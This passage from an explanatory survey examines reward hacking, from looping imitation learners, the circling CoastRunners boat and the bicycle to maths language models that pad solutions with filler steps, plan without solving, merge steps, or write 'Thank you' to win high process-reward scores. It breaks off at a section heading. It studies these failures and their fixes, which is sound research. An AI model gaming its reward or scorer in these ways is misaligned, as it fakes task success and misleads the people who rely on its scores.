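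Jena and colleagues object that all endings lead to the same end state. At gamma 0.99, that state is worth 99 times its reward per step, while the red door and a wrong door differ only in the rewards for the few steps before them. An agent can therefore earn nearly the full return at any door, as long as its trajectories end about as often and as early as the expert's. The method also requires access to the environment's code, or at least a wrapper around it, which a designer may not have.

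### Rewards that cancel a loop

Jena and colleagues propose leaving the ending alone and using log(D) − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward. An earlier method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, already used this formula. With their ideal discriminator, the reward is now R for an expert step and −R for any other. An agent that loops one move from the goal gets −R, +R, −R and so on, which adds up to −R / (1 + gamma) after discounting, while finishing gives +R. In the example with 10 steps and gamma 0.99, looping earns 8.19 and finishing earns 9.56, and no value of gamma reverses the order. Leaving early doesn't help either, since the agent must take at least one wrong step to do so.

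The table gives the share of tests in which each method completed the task.

| Step reward | Empty room | Key and door | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log(D) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log(D), with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned end-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log(D) − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

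The reward −log(1 − D) clearly fails. The evidence that the neutral reward beats log(D) is much weaker, because each figure rests on 60 trajectories from only three training runs, and in GoToDoor the gap is two or three trajectories. The end-state figures come from Jena and colleagues' own version of the method, which learns only from fresh trajectories, whereas the original reuses old ones. That change may explain some of the method's poor results.

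The proof for the neutral reward has two weak points. It assumes that the penalty for the wrong step is as large as the reward for the right step. If the discriminator gives D = 0.9 to the step forward and D = 0.3 to the step back, each loop has a total reward of 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, so the agent again gains by looping. The proof also compares an agent that already follows the expert with one that nearly does, so it doesn't cover an agent that has just started learning. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described that case. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low almost everywhere and nearly every step has a negative reward. If D is 0.1, a walking robot that falls after 20 steps gets a total reward of −44, while one that stays up badly for 1,000 steps gets −2,200, so the agent learns to fall.

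### What later tests found

Wang tried the neutral reward on the simulated bodies for which −log(1 − D) had matched the expert. The neutral reward scored about zero on the ant, the hopper and the two-legged walker, much like log(D). On another two-legged walker, it did poorly with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and very well with another. This suggests that even when the neutral reward has the right optimum, some optimisers can get stuck far from it. Wang concluded that survival bias may be rarer than people thought and the harm from negative rewards more common. That holds for his tasks, where trajectories end early mainly when a body falls, but the opposite is true in the grid worlds.

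Wang's results also include a positive reward that failed, e^D. It ranges from 1 to 2.7, so the agent gets at least 1 per step just for staying up, and imitating well can add at most 1.7. On a scale where 1 is the expert's level, the agent scored zero on the ant and 0.24 on the walker. The humanoid's oversized bonus had the same effect.

The end-state repair has held up better. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of design choices. In five of the tasks, a longer trajectory usually meant better behaviour, and on these −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when there was no end state. Orsini and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the agents' performance came from reward bias rather than imitation. The advantage disappeared once they added the end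 state, which they call crucial wherever trajectories vary in length. None of their tasks has a wrong door, so the study does not address Jena and colleagues' main objection.

Some newer methods learn the expected return of each action directly, without a separate reward, and can have the same flaw. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a point that must reach a target without entering a forbidden zone, where entering the zone ends the trajectory. An earlier method, which valued the time after the end at zero, did not reach the target consistently. *LS-IQ* instead used the value r / (1 − gamma), with a high r for endings in the expert's data and a low r for endings in the agent's, and the agent solved the task.

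This method also has trouble when a task can end in two ways. *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for drones that fly fast through forests, where a trajectory ends at the goal or in a collision. With the standard end-state rewards of +2 and −2, training was unstable because drones received high rewards for endings even when dangerously close to obstacles. Kim and colleagues lowered the +2 to 0. In the densest test forest, with the goal 60 metres away, their drones flew 40 metres on average, against 19 for the standard method. They also changed how they computed the end-state value, so the new rewards may not explain the whole gain.

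Other researchers choose the reward's sign to suit the task. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the neutral reward to train simulated road users, whose trajectories end early if they crash or leave the road. The discriminator usually identifies the simulated drivers correctly, so the average reward is negative, and the drivers tend to end their trajectories as fast as possible. An earlier version of the system added 5 to the reward at every step. But a more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, so adding 5 then gives drivers less incentive to stay on the road. The current version recomputes the offset in every round of training to hold the average reward at a chosen target.

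With an otherwise identical model, the adjustable offset cut collisions from 1.09% to 0.67% on one set of traffic recordings and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another, averaged over seven training runs. On the second set, the simulated cars ended up slightly further from where the real ones had gone. Raising the target further made the driving safer but eventually less realistic, because staying on the road began to outweigh driving like a person.

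Adding a positive amount works there because every early ending is a failure. In many robot-arm tasks the trajectory ends on success, so designers subtract an amount instead. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a fix that caps the learned reward and subtracts the cap at every step, so that the reward is always negative and the arm has an incentive to finish. Neither shift would be safe in GoToDoor, because a large positive one would keep the agent away from every door and a large negative one would send it to the nearest door.

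## A racing boat and a bicycle that go in circles

The imitation learners that looped one step short of the goal were following a learned reward. Agents learn the same kind of loop when a designer hand-writes a reward for an intermediate achievement, such as hitting a target or getting closer to a destination. If the agent can undo the achievement with little penalty and then repeat it, it can keep collecting the reward. Two early examples are a boat in a video game and a simulated bicycle.

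### A boat that outscored human players without finishing

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on this score. They had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would reflect a well-run race.

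The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit the targets just as they came back. While doing this it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

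Finishing the race therefore earns less than circling, so the optimiser worked, and a stronger one would only have circled more efficiently. The humanoid that stood still was the opposite case, since walking would have earned it more than twice as much. No single target is worth too much in the boat race, and the problem is how the targets add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a full race passes 60 targets and the lagoon yields 3 every ten seconds. After 200 seconds the circling boat has hit 60 targets, and every further circle puts it ahead of a boat that has finished and has none left to hit.

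OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. It could learn from people's judgements of its runs. Or it could train on many racing games and infer that finishing matters, though it might also infer something false, such as that driving off the road never matters much. The first two remedies can also lead to looping, as happened with the imitation learners and, in another game, with a reward learned from human judgements.

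### A bicycle rewarded for getting closer

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so a reward given only at the goal would teach it very little. They therefore added extra rewards to guide learning, a technique called reward shaping.

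The idea of shaping comes from behavioural psychology. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then only for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Because the trainer keeps changing what earns a treat, the dog can't keep earning treats by walking in and out of the closet. The designer of a learning program usually writes the reward once and leaves it unchanged.

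Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their first experiments. Getting nearer to the goal earned the agent a reward, and getting further from it cost nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Later accounts sometimes move the circle. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the agent as circling the goal.)

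Suppose an agent riding a bicycle receives 1 for every metre it gets closer to its goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other half, so each 126-metre lap earns about 40. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 once. The circling agent earns as much after 25 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres, and can keep going. If it lost 1 for every metre it moved away, each lap would earn nothing overall.

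The agent could earn more from this reward by riding most of the way to the goal before it starts circling, because heading straight for the goal earns 1 per metre, against about 0.32 on the circle. The optimiser is probably partly responsible for the circling at the start, as it was for the humanoid's behaviour. An agent that can barely steer still earns reward whenever it drifts toward the goal.

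This can also happen with a reward unrelated to distance. According to the web post *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. Parr writes that with such a reward, the robot vibrates against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer first gives every state s, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s), called its potential. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task's own reward,

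F = gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potentials are and however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Potential is much like height on a hillside, where a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height overall.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out a short proof. Take a trajectory that passes through states s0, s1, s2 and s3, and discount each added reward as usual:

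- step 1 adds gamma × Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)
- step 2 adds gamma² × Φ(s2) − gamma × Φ(s1)
- step 3 adds gamma³ × Φ(s3) − gamma² × Φ(s2)

In the total, Φ(s1) and Φ(s2) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancel. Only gamma³ × Φ(s3) − Φ(s0) remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it works for any number of steps N:

shaped return = original return + gamma^N × Φ(sN) − Φ(s0).

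The agent cannot influence Φ(s0), the potential of its starting state. The other extra term disappears if the trajectory ends in a state with zero potential, or if it continues forever with gamma below 1, since gamma^N then shrinks to zero. In both cases, the returns of all policies from a given start shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same. *Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that a policy that was nearly the best also remains nearly the best. The agent's only gain is that it learns earlier whether it is heading the right way.

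A loop starts and ends in the same state, so without discounting its added rewards sum to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, however long it is. With discounting, a loop of k steps adds (gamma^k − 1) × Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative, but looping still brings no advantage over going to a goal with potential zero. For example, at gamma 0.99, a two-step loop from a state with potential −10 adds 0.199. Repeating that loop forever adds 10 in total, the same as going to the goal.

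Parr notes that designers sometimes leave gamma out of the formula and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s), even though training discounts future rewards. The agent then receives (1 − gamma) × Φ(s′) more on every step than under the theorem's form, a survival bonus that grows with the potential. At gamma 0.99, the agent gets a bonus of 1 for every step it stays in a state with a potential of 100.

### Four states in a row

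Klassen illustrates the theorem with a row of four states, here labeled A, B, C and D, and a goal beyond D. Each move left or right gives a reward of −1, except the move from D to the goal, which gives 100 and ends the trajectory. There is no discounting. An agent starting at A gets the highest return by going straight to the goal, for a total of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right between the four states. Each move to the right then earns 2, and each move to the left still earns −1. An agent at D can step back to C and forward to D again for a net gain of 1, and it can repeat this without limit. After 100 repetitions, it has earned as much as reaching the goal would have given it.

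Now the designer instead assigns potentials of 0 to A, 3 to B, 6 to C, 9 to D and 0 to the goal. A move right still earns 2, but a move left earns −4, so moving left and back lowers the return by 2, as in the original task. The move into the goal earns 100 − 9 = 91. The table gives the returns for four ways of behaving, with a limit of 1,000 moves and a potential of zero wherever the trajectory stops.

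| Behaviour, starting at A | Original reward | 3 added per move right | Potentials added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 77 |
| Detours until the goal is the last possible move | −899 | 604 | −899 |
| Detours until the limit, no goal | −1,000 | 503 | −1,000 |

The last column matches the original rewards because A has potential 0. If A had potential 5, every number in that column would be 5 lower.

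As in the example of the report that was never handed in, whether the simple bonus does harm depends on gamma. At a gamma of 0.99, detouring forever from D is worth about 49, so an agent at D does better to finish and take the 100. At 0.999, detouring forever is worth about 499, so the best policy never finishes.

### Where the trajectory ends

Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9 instead of 0, so every agent that finishes earns 9 more. This is harmless in a task with one way to finish, but Grześ shows that it can change which policy is best when there are two. Suppose an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential zero at gamma 0.99, the first ending earns 990 and the second 100 + 9.9 = 109.9. The agent chooses the ending with a reward of 0, and would do so at any gamma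 above about 0.1.

The problem in the telescoped sum is the term gamma^N × Φ(sN), which depends on where the agent ends up. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the added reward on the final move, but then the potential of the state before that move no longer cancels. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the trajectory stops fixes the problem.

This includes trajectories that a step limit cuts off. A state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it and count as zero when time runs out there. An agent in the row of four that reaches D on its last permitted move therefore gets nothing for coming close, because it loses the 9 it gained on the way. Many designers would want to reward a near miss, but doing so changes the goal, and they should decide how much a near miss is worth compared with a success.

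### Why other added rewards are risky

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment. The idea is easiest to see without discounting. If the added rewards are not differences of potential, two routes between the same two states can collect different totals. Suppose the first route collects 5 more than the second. We can then invent a task in which the second route is better by 1 under the original reward. With the added reward, the first route scores 4 higher, so the agent takes the wrong one.

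The converse does not imply that every other added reward is harmful in every task. If all trajectories have the same length, a constant bonus per step doesn't change which policy is best. The original proof also assumed an environment in which the agent's moves are essentially unrestricted, so *Reward Shaping* calls the result a partial converse. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, strengthened it by treating these added rewards as a gradient, the mathematical term for slope.

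Shaping that satisfies the theorem also cannot add a goal that the original reward lacks. DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as badly designed shaping that changed the best policy from racing to circling. But OpenAI's agent trained on the game's own score, with no separate reward for finishing. Turning the target points into differences of potential would have removed the incentive to circle without creating one to race, since every trajectory from the same start would then earn the same return. The designers would first have needed to reward finishing fast, and could then have added potentials for progress along the course.

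Klassen describes a task of this kind that Ng and colleagues tested. An agent on a grid must pick up numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the potential rises with the number of flags collected. The state includes that number, so visiting a flag a second time does not raise the potential. The boat's reward did not track which targets it had already hit. Rewarding a maths model for the change in its process score, or a tool-using agent only for new progress, follows the same principle.

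Parr warns that a poor choice of potentials can still make an agent learn slowly and waste time exploring the wrong places, although the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

### Paying for means as if they were ends

Ideally, the potential of a state would equal its value, the return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. The best action would then earn 0 and every other action less, so each reward would show at once whether the move was a mistake. Nobody knows these values in advance, but a rough estimate still helps. In their grid experiments, where each move succeeds with a probability of 0.8, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps still to go as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential.

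Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent receiving these added rewards makes the same updates during learning as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The designer's knowledge therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct. If the designer adds the same knowledge as ordinary reward, experience never corrects it, because the agent is trained to maximize that reward.

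Marklund and colleagues argue that designers often make this mistake, which they call conflating reward with value. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning* that the distinction is easy to draw in chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0. A player protects the queen only because it helps to win, so keeping the queen has value but earns no reward. Sutton and Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

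The harm can be as large as possible even though the agent ends up in states that people value, as Marklund and colleagues showed with a three-state example. In the first state, the common state, the agent earns 0 and has only a small chance of moving on at each step. In the second, the instrumental goal, it earns −1 per step and can stay or move on to the third. In the third, the terminal goal, it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

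If M = 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. The worst policy moves to the second state and stays there forever, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer thinks of the second state as progress and gives it a reward of 1, a twentieth of M. A full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the second state earns 1 per step, so the agent stays. It gets nearly five times the proxy reward of an agent that makes the rounds, but the worst possible result by the true reward. Any reward above about 0.2 for the second state has the same effect.

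Mixing a little value into the true reward everywhere is a smaller error, but it can be enough to change the best policy. By Marklund and colleagues' formulas, the second state's value is 18.6 higher than the common state's. The terminal goal's is 19.8 higher, only slightly more, because the goal is one step from the second state. With a proxy of 94% true reward and 6% value, the best policy still keeps going on to the terminal goal, but at 93% and 7% it stays in the second state forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward once M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

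A task is this sensitive when the agent can't return often to states with high reward but can return often to states with high value and low reward. CoastRunners has a similar structure, since a boat can cross the finish line only once but can hit the lagoon's targets indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real tasks.

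### When people's choices teach the wrong reward

Designers can make this mistake without writing a reward. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A program then fits a reward function to their choices, as if people preferred the clip with the larger sum of rewards. But people also prefer a clip that ends in a promising position. Similarly, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

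Marklund and colleagues calculate what the program learns from pairs of one-move clips that start in the same state. The reward for that shared state cancels out, so only the state where each clip ends can explain the choice. People judge the end state by its value, but the program treats their judgment as a measure of reward. With enough data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state example, this produces the worst policy even when M is just above 1. From longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

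Something similar happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards in 2018, and the one playing this game stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and seldom jumped to catch him. Marklund and colleagues regard that as partly a different fault, because the learned reward also seemed to give credit for near misses.

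They also give a hypothetical example in which people could be harmed. Therapists treat obsessive compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist with a reward learned from professional transcripts might earn reward each time a patient briefly resists. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the highest return could come from repeating one-minute exercises indefinitely. A provider would notice and patch that behavior, but the system might then settle on another intermediate goal.

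One way to avoid the confusion is to learn reward and value separately. Van Roy describes a model of human choice that scores each clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns both from people's choices. The model can then attribute a preference for reaching the top of the ladder to value. If it does so correctly, an agent trained on the reward alone gets no reward for standing there.

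## Maths models that pad their solutions

When a language model writes a maths solution as a series of steps, a designer can reward each step as well as the final answer. The step scores usually come from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge whether each step is correct. Under different versions of this scheme, the models being trained to solve problems have added near-empty steps, planned without solving the problem, split one step into many, and packed a whole solution into a single step.

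In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the return from step rewards as a sum over K steps. In a maths solution, the model sets K by choosing how many steps to write and where each one ends. Any rule for combining the step scores therefore risks favouring some way of dividing the text into steps.

### How a process reward model judges a step

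A process reward model takes a problem and a solution up to the end of some step, and returns a number that estimates whether the work so far is correct. Training one requires many labelled steps, and human labelling is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that the best-known set, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels but covers only 12,000 problems.

A cheaper way to label steps needs only the known final answers. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) took sample solutions and had a language model continue from the end of each step eight times. They labelled a step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The process reward model learned to predict these labels. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, so a score of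 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step was labelled correct and 2.30 if it was not.

These labels record whether the solution can still reach the correct answer, not whether the step helped. An empty step in a sound solution leaves the rest as easy as before, so it would probably be labelled "correct".

Process reward models work well for choosing among finished solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained one on PRM800K and tested it on 1,024 solutions per problem from another language model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a single attempt was correct 42.4% of the time. Taking the most common of the 1,024 answers raised this to 57.4%, and taking the solution with the best step scores raised it to 62.6%. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the figures were 83.9%, 89.7% and 91.6%.

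Using a process reward model to choose among 1,024 finished solutions is safer than training the solver on its scores. The solver wrote those solutions without having learned from the scores, so they are unlikely to include a page of filler. Training moves the solver towards whatever scores well, including text unlike anything in the reward model's own training data. Researchers also often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, so a solution cannot move up the ranking by getting longer. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the step scores, so extra steps can raise the total.

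### Near-empty steps that outweigh a right answer

Gao and colleagues tested step rewards on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model received a "success reward" of 5 for a correct final answer, plus the score of every step, each between 0 and 1. They subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour.

Before training, the solver answered 24.90% of the MATH test problems correctly. Training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.58%. With step rewards added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after the first of five planned passes through the training data. Gao and colleagues reported that early figure because later passes made the solver much worse.

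The solutions had grown much longer. For example, a solution to a problem asking for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 began with short headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. "Step ready" scored 0.12 and "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The solution's return was 146.42.

A correct answer earns 5, and 42 filler steps at 0.12 each earn 5.04. A correct five-step solution with step scores of 0.95 therefore earns 5 + 4.75 = 9.75, while a wrong solution with the same five scores and 42 filler steps earns 4.75 + 5.04 = 9.79. The return of 146.42 equals the reward for about 29 correct answers. Even with a correct answer and the top score of 1 on every step, the solution would have needed at least 142 steps to reach it.

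In this sample the process reward model gave the filler fairly low scores, as a careful reader would. The problem came mainly from adding up scores that never fall below zero, as with the padded 40-step report. The scorer also contributed to the problem, since Gao and colleagues found that some meaningless or unnecessary steps scored highly.

A reward model that judges only the complete solution did not cause this problem, but adding its score did not improve accuracy, which was 30.57%. Gao and colleagues suggest that an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the training program can already check the answer.

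### Why a length penalty and an average both failed

The obvious fixes are to subtract a penalty for each step or to divide the return by the number of steps. Gao and colleagues tested both without training a solver. They took a correct solution, such as one to a problem about a boy sharing 220 baseball cards with his five brothers, and padded it in three ways: adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the closing sentence with the answer. They then compared the return of each padded version with that of the original.

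With a length penalty, the solutions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step earned much more than the original, as did the solution with a repeated closing sentence once it had enough copies. Subtracting a constant from each step removes the reward for padding only if the constant exceeds the padding's score, and a copy of a good step can score as well as the good step. If the copy scores 0.95 and the penalty is 0.4, each copy still earns 0.55. A penalty above 0.95 would give nearly every genuine step a negative reward, and the solver could then earn more by writing almost nothing.

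Averaging the step scores failed when the solver repeated its closing sentence. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.98, for an average of 0.89. Ten more copies of the last step raise the average to 0.96. Any padding that scores above the average raises it, so a solver can gain by repeating its best step.

Another common practice is to standardise the step scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. Gao and colleagues trained a solver this way, and it reached 29.66% after two passes through the data but fell to 12.36% after five.

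### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that put a ceiling on the total a solver can earn from its steps. The first, Clip, replaces each score with

min(score − η, 0),

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0, and one that scores 0.12 earns −0.78. The 42 filler steps that earned 5.04 now cost the solver about 33. A solution can earn at most 0 from its steps, so a solver can raise its return only by removing bad steps or by getting the answer right. The risk is the early exit, because when no step earns anything positive, a very short solution is the safest. The success reward of 5 gives the solver a reason to continue.

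The second repair, Delta, gives each step except the last two its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns 0 because the success reward already covers it.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Delta reward | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Sum of Delta rewards from this step on | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |

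Writing s1 to s4 for the first four scores, the rewards add up to

(s1 − s2) + (s2 − s3) + (s3 − s4) + s4 = s1.

Every score except the first cancels, so a solution of any length earns the first step's score plus the success reward, a total of at most 6. The scores cancel the same way from any later step, so each step except the last receives its own score plus the success reward.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. In shaping, the terms cancel to leave a quantity that nothing the agent does next can affect. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's reward, so the terms cancel to leave the score of the step the solver is now writing, which the solver can influence.

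The possible damage is small because the first step's score can vary by at most 1, while a correct answer is worth 5. A better-looking first step can therefore never make up for a loss of more than 20 percentage points in accuracy. The updates may also still slightly favour longer solutions, since an extra step receives its own positive score and stopping receives none. Clipping the scores before taking the differences removes this bias, because no clipped score is above zero.

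The table gives the solver's accuracy on MATH when it always picks the most likely next token and when it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

| Rewards during training | Most likely token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success reward and step scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success reward and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
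| Success reward and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success reward, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The two repairs together prevented the collapse, but they beat the success reward alone by about one percentage point in either setting. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five stronger models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the solver picked the most likely token, the combined repair changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. When it sampled, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The repaired step scores helped a little more reliably with sampled solutions, but most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the success reward.

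### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues based their fix, PURE, on how researchers use process reward models to select solutions. If a solution is only as good as its worst step, training should maximise the lowest step score instead of the sum of the scores. PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score as its return, and gives later steps 0.

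A solution from their training runs illustrates the difference. The problem was to rotate one complex number around another. The first three steps restated the task and laid out a plan, and the next six carried it out incorrectly. Their process reward model gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The last row of the table applies the worst-step rule exactly.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
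|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Sum from this step on | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Worst-step return | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

With summed scores, training makes the three planning steps more likely and the six solving steps less likely, so the solver learns to plan without solving. With the worst-step rule, training makes everything that led up to the worst error less likely.

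In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the rule. They multiply each score by a weight proportional to exp(−score / 0.1), with the weights adding up to 1, and then sum as usual. A designer can therefore adopt the rule by changing only the scores in the training program. In this example, the seventh step, which scored −0.70, would get about 82% of the weight.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks before being trained on about 8,000 problems. With summed step scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates, and by update 80 the average had fallen to around 30%. When the reward was based on each solution's worst step, with no answer checking, the model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when it was rewarded for correct answers. It also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.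 The best result, 53.3%, came from combining worst-step rewards on all problems with answer checking on a tenth of them.

That last gain is less reliable than it looks. Most of it comes from AMC23, a small benchmark where the combined method scored 82.5% and the answer-checking method 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods average about 46% and 45%. The scores also come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they don't reflect what happened to the models later.

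### Three new hacks and an old one

When a solution's reward is its lowest step score, an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it, so the solver no longer gains by padding and may gain by writing less. Two of the three hacks that Cheng and colleagues describe involve solutions that are too short.

The first reward hack, planning without solving, comes from adding up the per-step scores. On a trigonometry problem, one solver wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never put in any numbers.

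A second way to game the reward is to write the entire solution as one step. The program split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the solver stopped leaving blank lines. It did this because an early version of the method subtracted a baseline from each attempt's reward, equal to the average step reward of the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose two attempts both have a worst-step value of 0.8, but one has a single step and the other has ten. The single-step attempt's baseline is the other's average, 0.8 / 10 = 0.08, which leaves 0.72. The ten-step attempt's baseline is 0.8, which leaves 0. Cheng and colleagues solved this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum permitted length, which is the same for every attempt.

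In the third hack, the solver writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing instead of attempting the problem, and gets a high score. The process reward model scores text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows. With process rewards alone, this happened at about update 270 even under the worst-step rule, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every such run. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it in their main experiment.

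A later study, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), found the same two failures. A solver trained with a process reward model that had learned from supervised labels ended up writing empty or nonsensical responses. When the reward model was trained without such labels, the hacking began much later, and the solver wrote a single long step.

The effect of the worst-step rule also depends on how many answers are checked. *Logs of PURE*, the project's published training records, reports that summing scores was stable when all 8,000 problems had answers to check, averaging 51.2% compared with 50.9% for the worst-step rule. The solver that Gao and colleagues trained also had every answer checked, yet it collapsed. One likely reason is that their scores never fell below zero, so filler always earned reward, whereas Cheng and colleagues' model could give bad steps negative scores.

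Padding can return even with answer checking. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards on another 7-billion-parameter model, training was stable for 360 updates, and every highly repetitive solution in that period ended in a wrong answer. Then the answer checker accepted some long, repetitive solutions as correct, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried using a program that detects repeated text to give such solutions no reward, but this barely helped because the solver learned to repeat itself in different words.

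### Splitting steps and merging them

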